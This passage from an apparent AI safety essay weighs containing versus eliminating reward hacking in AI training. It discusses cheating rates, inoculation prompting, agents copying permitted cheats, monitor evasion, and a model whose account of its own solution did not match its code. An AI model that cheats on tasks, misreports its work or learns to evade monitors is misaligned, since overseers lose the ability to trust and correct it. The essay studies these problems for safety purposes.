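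The range in Gray Swan's results also suggests that low rates are achievable. The seven models with the lowest scores all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while several recent models from other companies cheated in at least 40% of runs. The scores are uncertain (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but not by enough to explain the gap between the best and worst models. A developer whose model cheats half the time therefore can't credibly claim to have reached the limit of what training can do.

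A defender can point out that even the best model did not score zero, and that a developer could not verify a zero anyway because some cases are hidden. *Will Our Current Institutions Allow Aligned AIs to Survive?* also acknowledges that preventing all undesired behaviour in training may be impossible, and that training a model out of cheating afterwards can leave it talking about the importance of honesty while it continues to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw something similar in a model that, after ordinary safety training on conversations, behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

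There may be no complete cure, but developers can try for one at much lower risk than doctors can. A developer can save a copy of the model, train it hard, test it, and return to the saved copy if the result looks worse, whereas a patient cannot go back to the tumour he had before aggressive treatment. Developers therefore have much less reason to choose between eradication and containment in advance, though they still have to be able to tell which version is worse.

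### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is the closest thing to deliberate tolerance in current AI training. During training, the developer adds an instruction that explicitly permits cheating, for instance by saying that it is welcome because it helps to find flaws in the training tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but because the instruction allows it, the model does not also learn to break rules. The developer removes the instruction before people use the model.

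MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by changing one line of the instructions. The model's wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, although it was still cheating on more than 99% of the training tasks by the end. This seems to support containment, because the technique tolerates the cheating instead of eliminating it.

But the experiment is evidence against competition as the explanation. The model learned to cheat on almost everything both with and without the extra line. If visible cheating held back worse conduct, both versions should have shown similarly little worse conduct. Instead, they differed greatly in how much they showed, and the main difference between them was whether the instructions allowed the cheating. The worse conduct seems to have depended more on what the model learned from cheating than on how much it cheated.

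The two methods also have different aims. Adaptive therapy keeps sensitive cells in the patient for as long as possible. Inoculation prompting accepts cheating in training so that less misconduct will appear in use, and a developer who used it would want the finished model not to cheat. The model may still do so, because it has had a lot of practice and may come across instructions that resemble the ones that permitted cheating in training.

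Permission can have the opposite effect on agents that are already at work. In Vaid's experiments, nearly every agent copied a cheat that was labelled as accepted. The two findings are compatible, because the instruction in training came before the cheating and changed what the model learned from it, while Vaid's agents were reading their teammates' submissions and could see from the label which cheats would pass. Developers therefore can't safely treat the success of inoculation prompting as a reason to relax about cheating in use.

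The inoculation prompting result can fairly be read as showing that permitting a fault can be safer than punishing it. A defender of the tumour model might keep that general idea, but the evidence for it doesn't come from cancer treatment. Inoculation prompting is equally promising whether adaptive therapy trials such as ANZadapt succeed or fail.

### The lessons that survive

Some of the practical advice from adaptive therapy applies to AI even if visible and hidden misbehaviour do not compete, but evidence that it works there has to come from studies of AI. The pilot's comparison was not randomised, so it is too weak to settle what works in men with prostate cancer, and it cannot show how an AI model will respond to training.

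One lesson is to check what kind of misbehaviour remains after training, as well as how much. When a measured rate falls from 13% to 0.4%, a developer should test the model in situations that look less like tests, and look for failures that the original monitor was not built to find. With Fable 5.2, for example, peralice at first thought that the automatic graders were wrong to mark some solutions as cheating, because the model's own account of them seemed honest. On closer inspection, the numbers it described using were slightly different from those in its code.

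Developers should also keep some measures out of training. If they penalise everything a monitor detects, the model may learn to avoid the monitor, and they would then lose their means of checking whether the training worked. This is the comparison's best argument for restraint. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that cheating and more serious misconduct rose together, so visible cheating may be a warning sign. But a developer can preserve that sign without tolerating the cheating, by leaving one monitor's findings out of the reward. If the two do rise together, reducing cheating at its source should help with both.

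A third lesson, from pest management, is to decide in advance how much damage justifies action. Redwood Research warns that the misbehaviour of fitness-seeking AIs might never be incriminating enough to make people much more cautious. A threshold set beforehand is harder for a developer to move when each new incident looks only slightly worse than the last. The threshold should depend on how much harm a fault could do in a particular setting, because a low average rate of faults can hide a disastrous one.

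A developer might reasonably accept a low rate of minor faults for a while, if people can easily notice and reverse them and more training would make the model harder to monitor. Occasionally skipping a test on a draft program could be one such fault, provided someone checks the program before anyone uses it. But if an agent could do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records, the developer should withhold the access that would allow it, whatever the agent's measured cheating rate.
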